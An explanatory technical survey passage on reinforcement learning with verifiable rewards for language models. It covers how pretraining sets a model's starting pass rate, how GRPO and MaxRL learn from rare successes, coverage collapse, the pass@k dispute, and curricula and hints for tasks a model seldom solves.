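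The extra data suited the test unusually well because they included more than a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The comparison therefore shows the value of relevant text more than the value of text in general. But a broader analysis also finds that more pretraining helps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to many combinations of pretraining and reward training, and finds that the amount of pretraining data largely determines how fast a model improves with reward, while model size has a weaker effect. When total compute is small, most of the final performance comes from pretraining, and the best share of compute for reward training grows as the total increases.

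Trainers can check whether a model is ready for reward training by sampling from it, which takes little compute. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reward training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This is partly because a model that starts out better will tend to end up better even if all models gain the same amount. The comparison is therefore better evidence about a model's final pass@k than about how much reward training will raise it.

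In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could control exactly how much relevant data their model saw because they generated all the training data themselves. The model had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems written as short stories. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

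In one experiment, the model's pretraining data included problems of all lengths set in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo. Any problems set in a second kind of story, such as teachers in a school, had only two operations. Reward training then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reward training did not carry the model's skill over to it. At 1%, the skill carried over, even to problems with 20 operations. The model needed the second kind's basic vocabulary and rules, which reward training could then combine with methods it had learned from the first kind.

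Another experiment varied the difficulty of the problems used for reward training. Pretraining had covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model occasionally solved when given 128 attempts, also improved its results on longer problems. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, where it had almost no success, did not bring the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the "edge of competence" and recommend choosing tasks that a model fails on the first try but solves within k tries.

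They also compared ways to split a fixed computing budget after pretraining between mid-training and reward training, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training here meant more next-token prediction. On the hardest problems, combining the two beat reward training alone by 10.8%. Using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reward training gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems in the 11 to 14 range, while a larger share of reward training helped more on problems beyond it.

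For coding agents, the evidence is limited. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified, one with mid-training on agent-related data and one without. After supervised fine-tuning, the mid-trained version solved 63.2% of the issues and the other solved 61.2%. The mid-trained version was still ahead after 20 updates of reward training, but neither version had improved. According to the paper, such a short run can't show whether mid-training increases the gain from reward training.

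### Ten ready-made base models

Experiments with artificial data and small models are easier to control, but most trainers start from a published model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same recipe to ten published models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and used about 8,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks improved. The table shows the percentage of problems that seven of the models solved on two of those benchmarks, before and after reward training.

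| Base model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 75.0 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 28.4 | 78.5 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 36.7 | 49.5 | 15.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 39.7 | 79.2 | 13.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 55.7 | 74.4 | 29.6 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 78.6 | 92.0 | 43.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 92.9 | 95.9 | 68.6 | 82.4 |

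The starting score is a poor guide to the gain. Mistral 7B started well below the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K and finished far above it. A low score can mean that a model doesn't know how to solve the problems, but it can also mean that the model rambles on, ignores instructions or presents its answer in a way the checker can't read. Several of these models had such trouble at first. Reward training can remove it quickly, so part of the largest jumps probably reflects knowledge that the first test failed to bring out. (The researchers also took the most probable token at each step when testing most base models, and drew tokens at random when testing the trained ones.)

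The choice of problems mattered as much as the choice of model. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B only on the harder MATH problems, it rarely earned a reward. Its answers grew longer without improving, and training broke down. Qwen-2.5 7B, a model of the same size, did better when trained on those problems than when trained on easier ones.

Strict format requirements could also push a model below the threshold. In one comparison, an answer outside a prescribed box earned −1, even if it was correct. Llama-3.1 8B, which was bad at following such instructions, optimized for the format, failed to learn the mathematics and eventually collapsed. The model had the same mathematical ability in both versions of the experiment, but the stricter reward counted many of its correct answers as failures.

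Small models can also learn from reward as agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. Averaged over seven benchmarks, its answers exactly matched the expected ones 9.2% of the time before this training and 27.1% to 30.7% afterward, depending on the reward. Rewarding only exact matches worked worst, even when success was measured by exact matches, and two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words did better.

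### How the threshold depends on the task

The amount of pretraining a model needs varies too much between tasks to state as a single number. For grade-school problems, models needed 4 to 10 billion tokens from a mixture rich in mathematics. For competition problems, 50 billion tokens of the same mixture were enough for some improvement, but 10 billion more of the right kind made a large difference.

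The threshold is a little easier to express as a pass rate. A few percent can be enough if the trainer samples enough attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, groups of 32 attempts contain both passes and failures about three times as often as groups of eight. Bansal and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem, while Zeng and colleagues used eight. This may be one reason that Mistral 7B, which scored 4.2% on MATH problems of all levels, broke down on the harder ones. The pass rate alone can be misleading, because on parity problems a model can pass half the time by guessing.

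A model also needs more skill to reach the same pass rate on a longer task. Suppose again that every step must succeed and that the steps are independent. To reach a pass rate of 2%, a model must get each step right 46% of the time on a five-step word problem, 82% of the time on a 20-step task, and 94% of the time in a 64-turn coding session. A model that has only just become able to learn arithmetic from reward is therefore still far from being able to learn software engineering from it.

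## What happens once a model succeeds some of the time?

Once a model solves a task occasionally, training has successes to reinforce, and reinforcing them makes further successes more frequent. The pass rate can stay close to zero for most of a training run and then climb to one half in a small fraction of that time. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned something new or has only become reliable at something it could already do.

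### Slow, then sudden

The simplest model of this process has two possible outputs, one right and one wrong. A single adjustable score, θ, sets the pass rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A score of 0 gives a pass rate of 50%, and a score of −9.2 gives 0.01%. Raising the score slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p(1 − p) is also the gradient of the average reward. Plain reward training changes the score in proportion to this gradient, and the score then changes the pass rate by the same factor again:

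growth of p = p²(1 − p)²

Other training methods change only the scale of the gradient. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several common methods each maximize an increasing function of p. Plain reward training maximizes p itself. GRPO with large groups maximizes the arcsine of √p, which divides the plain gradient by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)). Showing the model the right answer maximizes log p, which divides the plain gradient by p.

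| Training method | Growth of p | Updates to reach 50% from p₀, roughly | From p₀ = 0.0001 | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward training | p²(1 − p)² | 1/p₀ | 10,017 | 108 |
| GRPO, large groups | (p(1 − p))^1.5 | 2/√p₀ | 200 | 20 |
| Right answer shown | p(1 − p)² | ln(1/p₀) | 10 | 103 |

The last two columns show solutions to the growth equations, assuming exact gradients and a learning rate of 1. Under plain reward training, half of the 10,017 updates only raise the pass rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, while the last 13 raise it from 10% to 50%. The pass rate is still below 1% after 9,900 updates, so a trainer who stopped there would miss the rise to 50% over the next 117.

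Exact gradients leave out the step that takes the most computation, which is finding a success to learn from. At a pass rate of 0.0001, a model needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Suppose a trainer samples until the model gives the right answer once, makes one update on that answer and starts again. Davis and Recht show that this procedure maximizes log p. In the two-outcome model it needs only about ten updates, but it also needs about 16,000 attempts, 10,000 of them before the first update. Plain reward training without a baseline updates after every attempt but needs just as many attempts, because its updates change the model only after a success, and by the same amount. The difference between 10,017 updates and 10 is therefore a poor guide to the number of attempts needed.

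Small groups also take away most of GRPO's benefit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the same one-score model to calculate how much is lost. With eight attempts at a pass rate of 5%, the average GRPO update is 54% of its size with a very large group, and reaching 95% takes a group of 69. By their formula, the figure for groups of eight falls below 3% at a pass rate of 0.0001, because nearly all of them fail completely. The 200 updates in the table then become about 3,800.

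The model also covers just one task, but real tasks share the same weights, so progress on one can help or harm another. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that must apply a chain of simple operations in order and is rewarded only for the final result. Beyond a certain chain length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. If the training tasks include a large jump in length, the reward stays flat for a long time and then rises abruptly. Models learning to multiply numbers of different lengths showed similar plateaus and abrupt rises.

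Reward curves from language models can follow a regular pattern too. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) fits a three-phase formula to the training rewards of three models at two group sizes, with an R² of at least 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit is useful for forecasting a run but is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because other formulas can produce similar curves.

### More weight for tasks a model rarely solves

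MaxRL, the method that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduced in February 2026, tries to get the fast growth of log p from ordinary groups of attempts. It starts from an identity:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, so maximizing log p means maximizing the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. Plain reward training keeps only the first term. The later terms matter when p is small. Doubling a 1% pass rate adds one percentage point to pass@1 but raises pass@100 from 63% to 87%. With N attempts per task, MaxRL includes about N terms, so extra attempts bring its objective closer to log p. In plain reward training, they only reduce the noise.

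The method's code differs from GRPO's by one line, which divides each advantage by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation. The table shows the advantage of each success and each failure in a group of eight.

| Successes in the group | No division | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +7 and −1 |
| 4 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
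| 7 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.14 and −1 |

A lone success in a group gets much more weight under MaxRL than under GRPO, and that weight grows with group size. In the two-outcome model with groups of eight, MaxRL would need about 1,400 updates to raise the success rate from 0.0001 to one half, while GRPO would need about 3,800.

The paper's first experiment used image classification, where training can also maximize log p exactly. Plain reward training made little progress from a low initial pass rate, even with very many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL nearly matched the results of exact training.

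A second experiment used a small transformer with about 3 million weights. Brief supervised training gave it a nonzero pass rate, and it was then trained on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128. RLOO subtracts a baseline from the reward but does not divide the result. MaxRL with 16 attempts also did better than GRPO with 128.

When a model with 360 million weights trained on the same grade-school problems for up to 50 passes, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO and RLOO at first. Those two peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. MaxRL's pass@k also stayed above the base model's for much of the run, while pass@k under GRPO and RLOO fell far below it.

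The largest test used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, it improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO version. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to get the same result.

These results are good, but they come from the method's developers and do not cover agents that work over many turns. Davis and Recht are skeptical that any one objective is best in general. With a single task, or a model flexible enough to solve every task, maximizing p, arcsin √p or log p leads to the same final policy. The choice matters when tasks compete for the same weights.

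### Why the last few percent are slow

The growth equations contain 1 − p as well as p, so learning slows again as the model approaches perfect reliability. At a pass rate of 99%, only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures and so are useful for training, the same share as at a pass rate of 1%.

Showing the model the right answer hardly helps once it succeeds most of the time. A model that already gives the answer a probability of 99% has little to gain from seeing it again, which is why the first and third rows of the growth table show almost the same number of updates to get from 50% to 99%. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the gap to the best possible reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Plain reward training in the two-outcome model is no faster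 than that, taking about 108 updates to get from 50% to 99% and about 1,013 to get from 50% to 99.9%.

That last improvement can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task. If a task has 100 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes the task in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task in 90% of attempts.

A fixed set of tasks therefore provides less and less signal as a model improves. Bay and Yearick calculated that, for 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all right or all wrong. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. In their calculation, this raised those problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. The extra weight may be undesirable for easy problems. A single failure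 among eight attempts gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO but only −1 under MaxRL, and the MaxRL paper conjectures that GRPO's emphasis on easy tasks helps make the model's answers less varied.

### When reward rises and the best answer gets rarer

With only two outcomes, the right answer can only become more likely. With three, it can become rarer while the average reward rises.

Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, 10% of the time. It gives a nearly correct answer, worth 0.9, 80% of the time, and a useless answer, worth 0, the other 10%. The average reward is 0.82, so both better answers have a positive advantage. But the exact gradient for each answer's score is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the nearly correct one. The nearly correct answer's score rises faster because the model gives that answer eight times as often.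 One update raises the average reward to 0.83 but lowers the probability of the best answer to 9.7%. That probability keeps falling, to just under 8%, before it recovers.

In November 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proved that this can get much worse. Huang and colleagues, who wrote it, constructed a problem in which the base model has good coverage, with the best answer appearing at least once in six attempts on average. Plain reward training then makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. They call this *coverage collapse*. If ε is the permitted gap to the maximum reward, the average number of attempts needed to see the best answer grows to

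C = e^(constant/√ε)

and the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to C/√ε. Reducing ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between tasks is to blame.

A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak starts pulling the model back only after the best answer has become exponentially rare.

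In theory, it helps to update the reference copy periodically. The trainer uses a strong penalty to keep the model close to the reference, where improvement is easy, then replaces the reference with the current model and repeats. Each stage changes the model only a little, but the changes accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with such *reference resets* reach nearly the best reward, using an amount of sampling and computation that depends on the base model's coverage. The proof applies to models whose features stay fixed while training changes only how those features are weighted. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference, but that alone doesn't show that coverage collapse was limiting their models.

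In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) instead change the gradient by reweighting each sampled action according to its advantage and how unlikely it was, so that rare actions with poor results no longer help keep the policy trapped. They prove that, for simple choice problems, the time to escape a bad starting point grows only logarithmically with how bad it is, whereas ordinary policy gradients can take exponentially long.

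This pure form of coverage collapse requires partial rewards, between 0 and 1. When a single task is graded pass or fail, the average reward equals the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. A coding agent could have this problem if its reward were the share of tests passed, because a patch that passes 90% of them could displace a complete fix. Pass-or-fail training can also lose coverage when the same weights are used for several tasks, because the average pass rate can rise while the model gets worse at some tasks.

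### New abilities or more reliable ones?

That possibility is central to the dispute over what reward training does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training by giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images.

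In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On a hard mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. They concluded that reward training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ones. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested.

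They checked several other explanations. A base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, so lucky guesses were not the main explanation. Making the trained model's output more random helped only a little, as did using 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8. A penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

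Another part of their evidence is weaker. They showed that the base model assigned a high average probability per token to the trained model's answers. But they tested only two problems, and a high average can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would almost never produce.

A fall in pass@k also doesn't mean that a model has lost ability overall. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, while its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 80%. Most users would prefer the trained model, but someone with a reliable checker and a large budget might prefer the base model.

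*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves when such a trade-off is unavoidable. In its simplified model, training shifts probability between strategies that many tasks share. Once strategies have specialized in different tasks, any update that raises the average pass@1 lowers the pass rate on at least one task. If the hardest tasks are among those whose pass rates fall, the base model must overtake the trained one when both are given enough attempts.

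*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains why ordinary training seldom improves pass@k for large k. To raise pass@k, training has to increase the probability of solutions that appear about once in k attempts, but GRPO mostly reinforces solutions that are already common. In the paper's experiments, GRPO improved pass@k substantially for k from 1 to 16, but much less for larger k.

A pass-or-fail reward also does not encourage a model to keep several solutions to the same task. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always repeats one correct answer earns the same perfect score as one that uses many. A natural goal would be the *filtered model*, which gives only correct answers but keeps their relative frequencies from the base model. If training also penalizes moving away from the base model, the best-scoring model approaches the filtered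 model as the penalty weakens toward zero, provided that the network can represent the filtered model exactly.

Real networks usually can't, and Dymetman shows why that matters with a toy example of three correct and two wrong answers. One imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly the same mix of correct answers as the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of its attempts. In this example, the second policy scores higher in reward training once the penalty strength, β, falls below about 0.064, because the extra five points of accuracy then outweigh the lost variety.

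Reward training does not always reduce pass@k. MaxRL raised it in most of its tests, and in a Harvard study of successive pretraining checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. When they applied reward training directly to a checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school problems. When they fine-tuned the model first, that stage raised pass@32 considerably, and the reward training that followed lowered it slightly while still improving pass@1. They hypothesize that a model that has already seen solutions to the training problems refines what it knows instead of exploring.

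That can't be the whole explanation for Yue and colleagues' result, because their mathematics experiments also started from base models without supervised fine-tuning. Two other differences may matter more. Bansal and colleagues measured at most 32 attempts, while many of the reversals in Yue and colleagues' study appeared only with more attempts. Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints were also much weaker, so they had far more room to improve.

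The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Any text has some probability under a base model, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that the base model could already do a task is therefore informative only with a realistic limit on the number of attempts. If training raises an agent's reliability on each step of a 20-step task from 50% to 95%, its pass rate rises from about one in a million to 36%. The base model could already do each step half the time, but it would have had only a 0.1% chance of finishing the task in 1,024 attempts, so for practical purposes the trained agent has a new ability.

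Yue and colleagues tested single answers rather than long sessions with tools, so their experiments do not settle whether this happens in practice. They name training over many turns as a possible way past the limits they found. If the base model practically never does one of the 20 steps, making the other 19 reliable will not complete the task. Even when the model can do every step, a reward for the full task would arrive too rarely to improve them, so the agent would first have to become reliable on something shorter.

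## Can a model learn a task it never solves if only the tasks change?

A model can learn such a task, at least when some of the other tasks teach skills that the task requires. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a small language model on a type of puzzle with four different methods, and it never solved one. When they added easier puzzles of the same type, the model learned to solve the hard ones too, with the same pass-or-fail reward and the simplest of the four methods.

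### Four methods that could not get started

The puzzles use a *star graph*, which has a central node and several branches, each a chain of nodes. The prompt lists which nodes are connected and names the node at the end of one branch. The model must write the path from the center to that node. A 10-by-10 graph has ten branches of length ten.

The base model had 1.5 billion parameters and could reason in text before answering. A model that followed branches without mistakes would be right about one time in ten by picking a branch at random. The base model was never right, so it presumably made mistakes following branches as well as choosing the wrong ones.

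The model was trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. It made five attempts at each puzzle and all of them failed, so every advantage was zero.

VinePPO gives credit to individual reasoning steps. The model completes an attempt three times from just before a step and three times from just after it, and the step's advantage is the change in success rate. A step that raises the success rate from one in three to two in three has an advantage of +0.33. On the 10-by-10 graphs, no continuation reached the right answer, so every step had an advantage of zero.

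Progress rewards work similarly, except that a different policy, called the prover, completes the attempts. Choosing a prover is difficult because a weak one fails wherever it starts and a strong one succeeds almost wherever it starts, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad. Prakash and Buvanesh's first prover never succeeded, so they tried two stronger ones, based on models that solved about 65% and 85% of the 10-by-10 puzzles. About half of all steps then received some credit, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers were too unlike this model, so a step that helped a prover did not necessarily help the model.

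The fourth method, best-of-N-aware training, aims for at least one success among N attempts, which is meant to make the attempts more varied. Its heavy penalties for failure also led to repeated characters. It failed even on 5-by-5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO could learn.

To rule out software bugs, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried 3-by-3 graphs, which the base model solved about 20% of the time. The model learned to solve these with all four methods, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. More precise credit assignment therefore helped when the model sometimes succeeded, but could not produce the first success.

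### Which easier tasks help

The researchers then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training puzzles, mixing 10-by-10 graphs with smaller ones in equal shares.

| Puzzles added to the 10-by-10 ones | Did the model learn the 10-by-10 puzzles? | What it learned from the added puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes | A method that also worked on larger graphs |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No | To explore only two branches before answering |
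| 5 branches of length 2 | No | To look up the answer in the list of connections |
| All three kinds | Yes | To solve every kind in the mixture |

In the two mixtures that failed, the average reward rose to about 0.5 and stayed there, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Its shortcuts were good enough for the small graphs. A graph with five branches of length five is harder to solve by shortcut, so training on it rewards following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next one, which also works with ten branches.

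Much of this skill carries over without any practice on the hard puzzles. The model used as a prover had trained only on 5-by-5 graphs, but it solved 65% of the 10-by-10 graphs. At that pass rate, 88% of groups of five attempts contain both successes and failures, so the hard puzzles now provide a regular signal. The model that solved 85% of the 10-by-10 graphs had trained on both sizes.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which tasks will have this effect. Their evidence is limited because the mixture of all sizes included the 5-by-5 graphs, which were sufficient on their own. The experiment therefore shows that the useless puzzles did no harm, but not that a broad mixture will usually contain a useful one.

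The researchers also say that their findings may not apply to mathematics or programming, and that the model must be able to solve some of the easier tasks from the start. They tested only one model, though they expect others to behave similarly. Star graphs are also unusually convenient, because changing two numbers produces an easier version that requires the same method. If an agent can't fix a certain bug, its trainer has no similar numbers to change, and training on a much smaller bug may teach the agent a shortcut, as the two-branch graphs did.

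The need for intermediate difficulty matches the "edge of competence" that Zhang, Neubig and Yue found in arithmetic problems.

### When more attempts are enough

If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a trainer can have it try more times. Two research groups tested this and reached different conclusions.

Pu and colleagues argue that reward training on long tasks seems to reach a ceiling partly because the model gets too few attempts at each task. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on 90 AppWorld tasks, making 32 attempts at every task before each of 90 updates. Within about ten updates, there were no longer any tasks on which all 32 attempts failed. The hardest tasks kept giving mixed results long after the model was reliably solving the easy ones, and training without the hardest tasks lowered the final score by 6 points. The trained model completed 79.5% of the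 standard test tasks. With eight attempts per task instead of 32, the score was 16.4 points lower.

Bansal and colleagues found that training with 5 attempts per problem led to about the same final accuracy as training with 64, on both a hard set of grade-school problems and an easier one. They sorted the problems by sampling 64 answers to each and counting how often the base model was right. The hard set contained 10,000 problems with at most eight correct answers. Training with 64 attempts took fewer updates, but training with 5 took less computation, especially on the hard problems.

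The main difference is what each group held constant. Pu and colleagues compared runs with the same number of updates, so the run with eight attempts per task made about 65,000 attempts in total and the run with 32 made about 259,000. They acknowledge that the smaller run had less sampling, and they trained each version only once. Bansal and colleagues trained until accuracy stopped improving and also compared runs by how much computation each used.

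Small groups do no worse than large ones when the total number of attempts is fixed. Suppose a trainer can use 320 attempts on problems with a pass rate of 1%. Five groups of 64 contain 2.4 mixed groups on average, while 64 groups of five contain 3.1. The expected number of successes is 3.2 either way. Large groups provide more signal per update, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts needed to find a success.

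The number and similarity of tasks may also matter. With 10,000 similar problems, a success on one can help with many others, so a trainer can move on from a problem after five failures. Pu and colleagues had only 90 tasks, some long and unlike the rest, and had to keep returning to the same ones. Larger groups may also have made each of their updates more reliable, although their experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the additional sampling.

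Neither experiment shows that more attempts can teach a model a task it effectively never solves. On AppWorld, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared early, so the model was soon solving every task at least some of the time.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Trainers can also limit updates to tasks that currently give a signal. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a version of this called *dynamic sampling*. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The software discards problems where all attempts passed or all failed, and samples new ones until the batch is full.

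The researchers trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Adding dynamic sampling raised its score from 42% to 50%. It was the last of five changes they added, so the gain might have been different in another order. They report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates.

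*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favorable result for dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked at around update 75, and after that the model improved less with dynamic sampling than without it. The extra sampling also took considerably more compute.

Discarding groups can't teach a model its hardest tasks, because the filter discards most groups from those tasks. At a pass rate of 1%, it keeps about 15% of groups of 16 attempts. At 10⁻⁵, it keeps about one in 6,000. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection and gives harder problems more attempts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems. Both approaches help a model learn from tasks it seldom solves, but they still require a first success.

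### Starting near the end of a known solution

An agent that can't complete a whole task may be able to complete its last few steps. Suppose it gets each step right 70% of the time. It completes a 20-step task in only 0.08% of attempts, but if it starts five steps from the end, it succeeds 17% of the time, and 77% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. A *reverse curriculum* starts training near the end of a task and moves the start backwards. Salimans and Chen trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge this way, moving the start backwards along a recording of the game.

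*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language-model agents. The method requires a recording of one successful run for each training task. The agent starts with the recorded history up to a point near the end and must finish the task alone. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back a fixed number of steps, and this repeats until the agent can start from the beginning.

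As the start moves back, attempts get longer and it becomes harder to tell which actions mattered. Du and colleagues therefore divide each attempt into two parts. The agent first makes eight short openings from the current start. It then tries twice to finish the task from each distinct place those openings reach. They judge each place by how often the tries from it succeed.

Suppose six openings lead to place A, from which both finishes succeed, and two lead to place B, from which one finish succeeds and one fails. The eight openings have an average value of (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.875. The openings that lead to A get an advantage of +0.125, and those that lead to B get −0.375. The two finishes from B are compared only with each other, so the successful one gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. The finishes from A get zero because both succeed.

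Once the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning, a second stage trains it from places it reaches on its own, because a recording shows only one route and the agent will often leave it.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Model and benchmark | Success without training | GRPO | Reverse curriculum with split credit |
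|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, ALFWorld | 4.1% | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| 7 billion weights, ALFWorld | 14.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 billion weights, WebShop | 5.2% | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion weights, WebShop | 7.8% | 66.1% | 82.6% |

The figures for GRPO come from an earlier paper, but the new study also measured what each part of its method contributes, using the smaller model on WebShop. Moving the start backwards gave 68.8%, adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and splitting the credit in both stages raised it to 80.2%.

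These tasks were not impossible for the base models, and GRPO learned many of them without recordings. The results show that a reverse curriculum can improve training when the model already succeeds sometimes. The stronger evidence that it can produce a *first* success still comes from Montezuma's Revenge.

A trainer needs two things from outside the model: a successful run of each training task, and software that can restart the task from any point in that run. The run is the harder of the two to get when no agent has solved the task. A person may have to complete the task step by step, and an accepted bug fix shows only the final change to the code. Du and colleagues note that training can still stall if every attempt to finish from every sampled point fails, because all the advantages are then zero again.

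### Hints that disappear after training

A known solution can also be used to write hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe SAGE, a method in which the model first attempts a problem without help. If every attempt in the group fails, the software shows the model a reference solution and asks it to write a hint that doesn't reveal the answer. The model then tries again with the hint in its prompt. If it still fails, it gets a more detailed hint, up to a third level. The reward still depends only on the final answer, and the model gets no hints when it is tested.

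One example problem is to find all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The mildest hint suggests rewriting both numerals as expressions in the base b. The most detailed hint gives 17 as b + 7 and 97 as 9b + 7, and suggests subtracting a multiple of b + 7 to eliminate b. The model still has to work out that b + 7 must divide 56, and that b is therefore 21 or 49.

Liao and colleagues trained three models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives each model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks and the share of training problems that the model never answered correctly during the run.

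| Model | Score before training | Score with GRPO | Score with hints | Never solved with GRPO | Never solved with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.8 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The last column counts answers the model gave with a hint, so it doesn't show how many of those problems the model can now solve without one. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the skill carries over, and they were only one or two points higher than GRPO's. Even with hints, the weakest model failed every attempt at 30% of its training problems.

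Hints made a larger difference in an experiment with 4,500 problems chosen because earlier training had never produced a correct answer to them. Liao and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem and a shorter limit on answer length, which lowered the starting score of Qwen3 4B to 53.3. Training without hints raised the score only to 54.1, and further training lowered it, apparently because the model overfitted to the few problems it could solve. Hints from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised the score to 56.5. Hints that Qwen3 4B wrote for itself during training raised it to 58.3, and adjusting how detailed the hints were for each problem raised it to 59.2.

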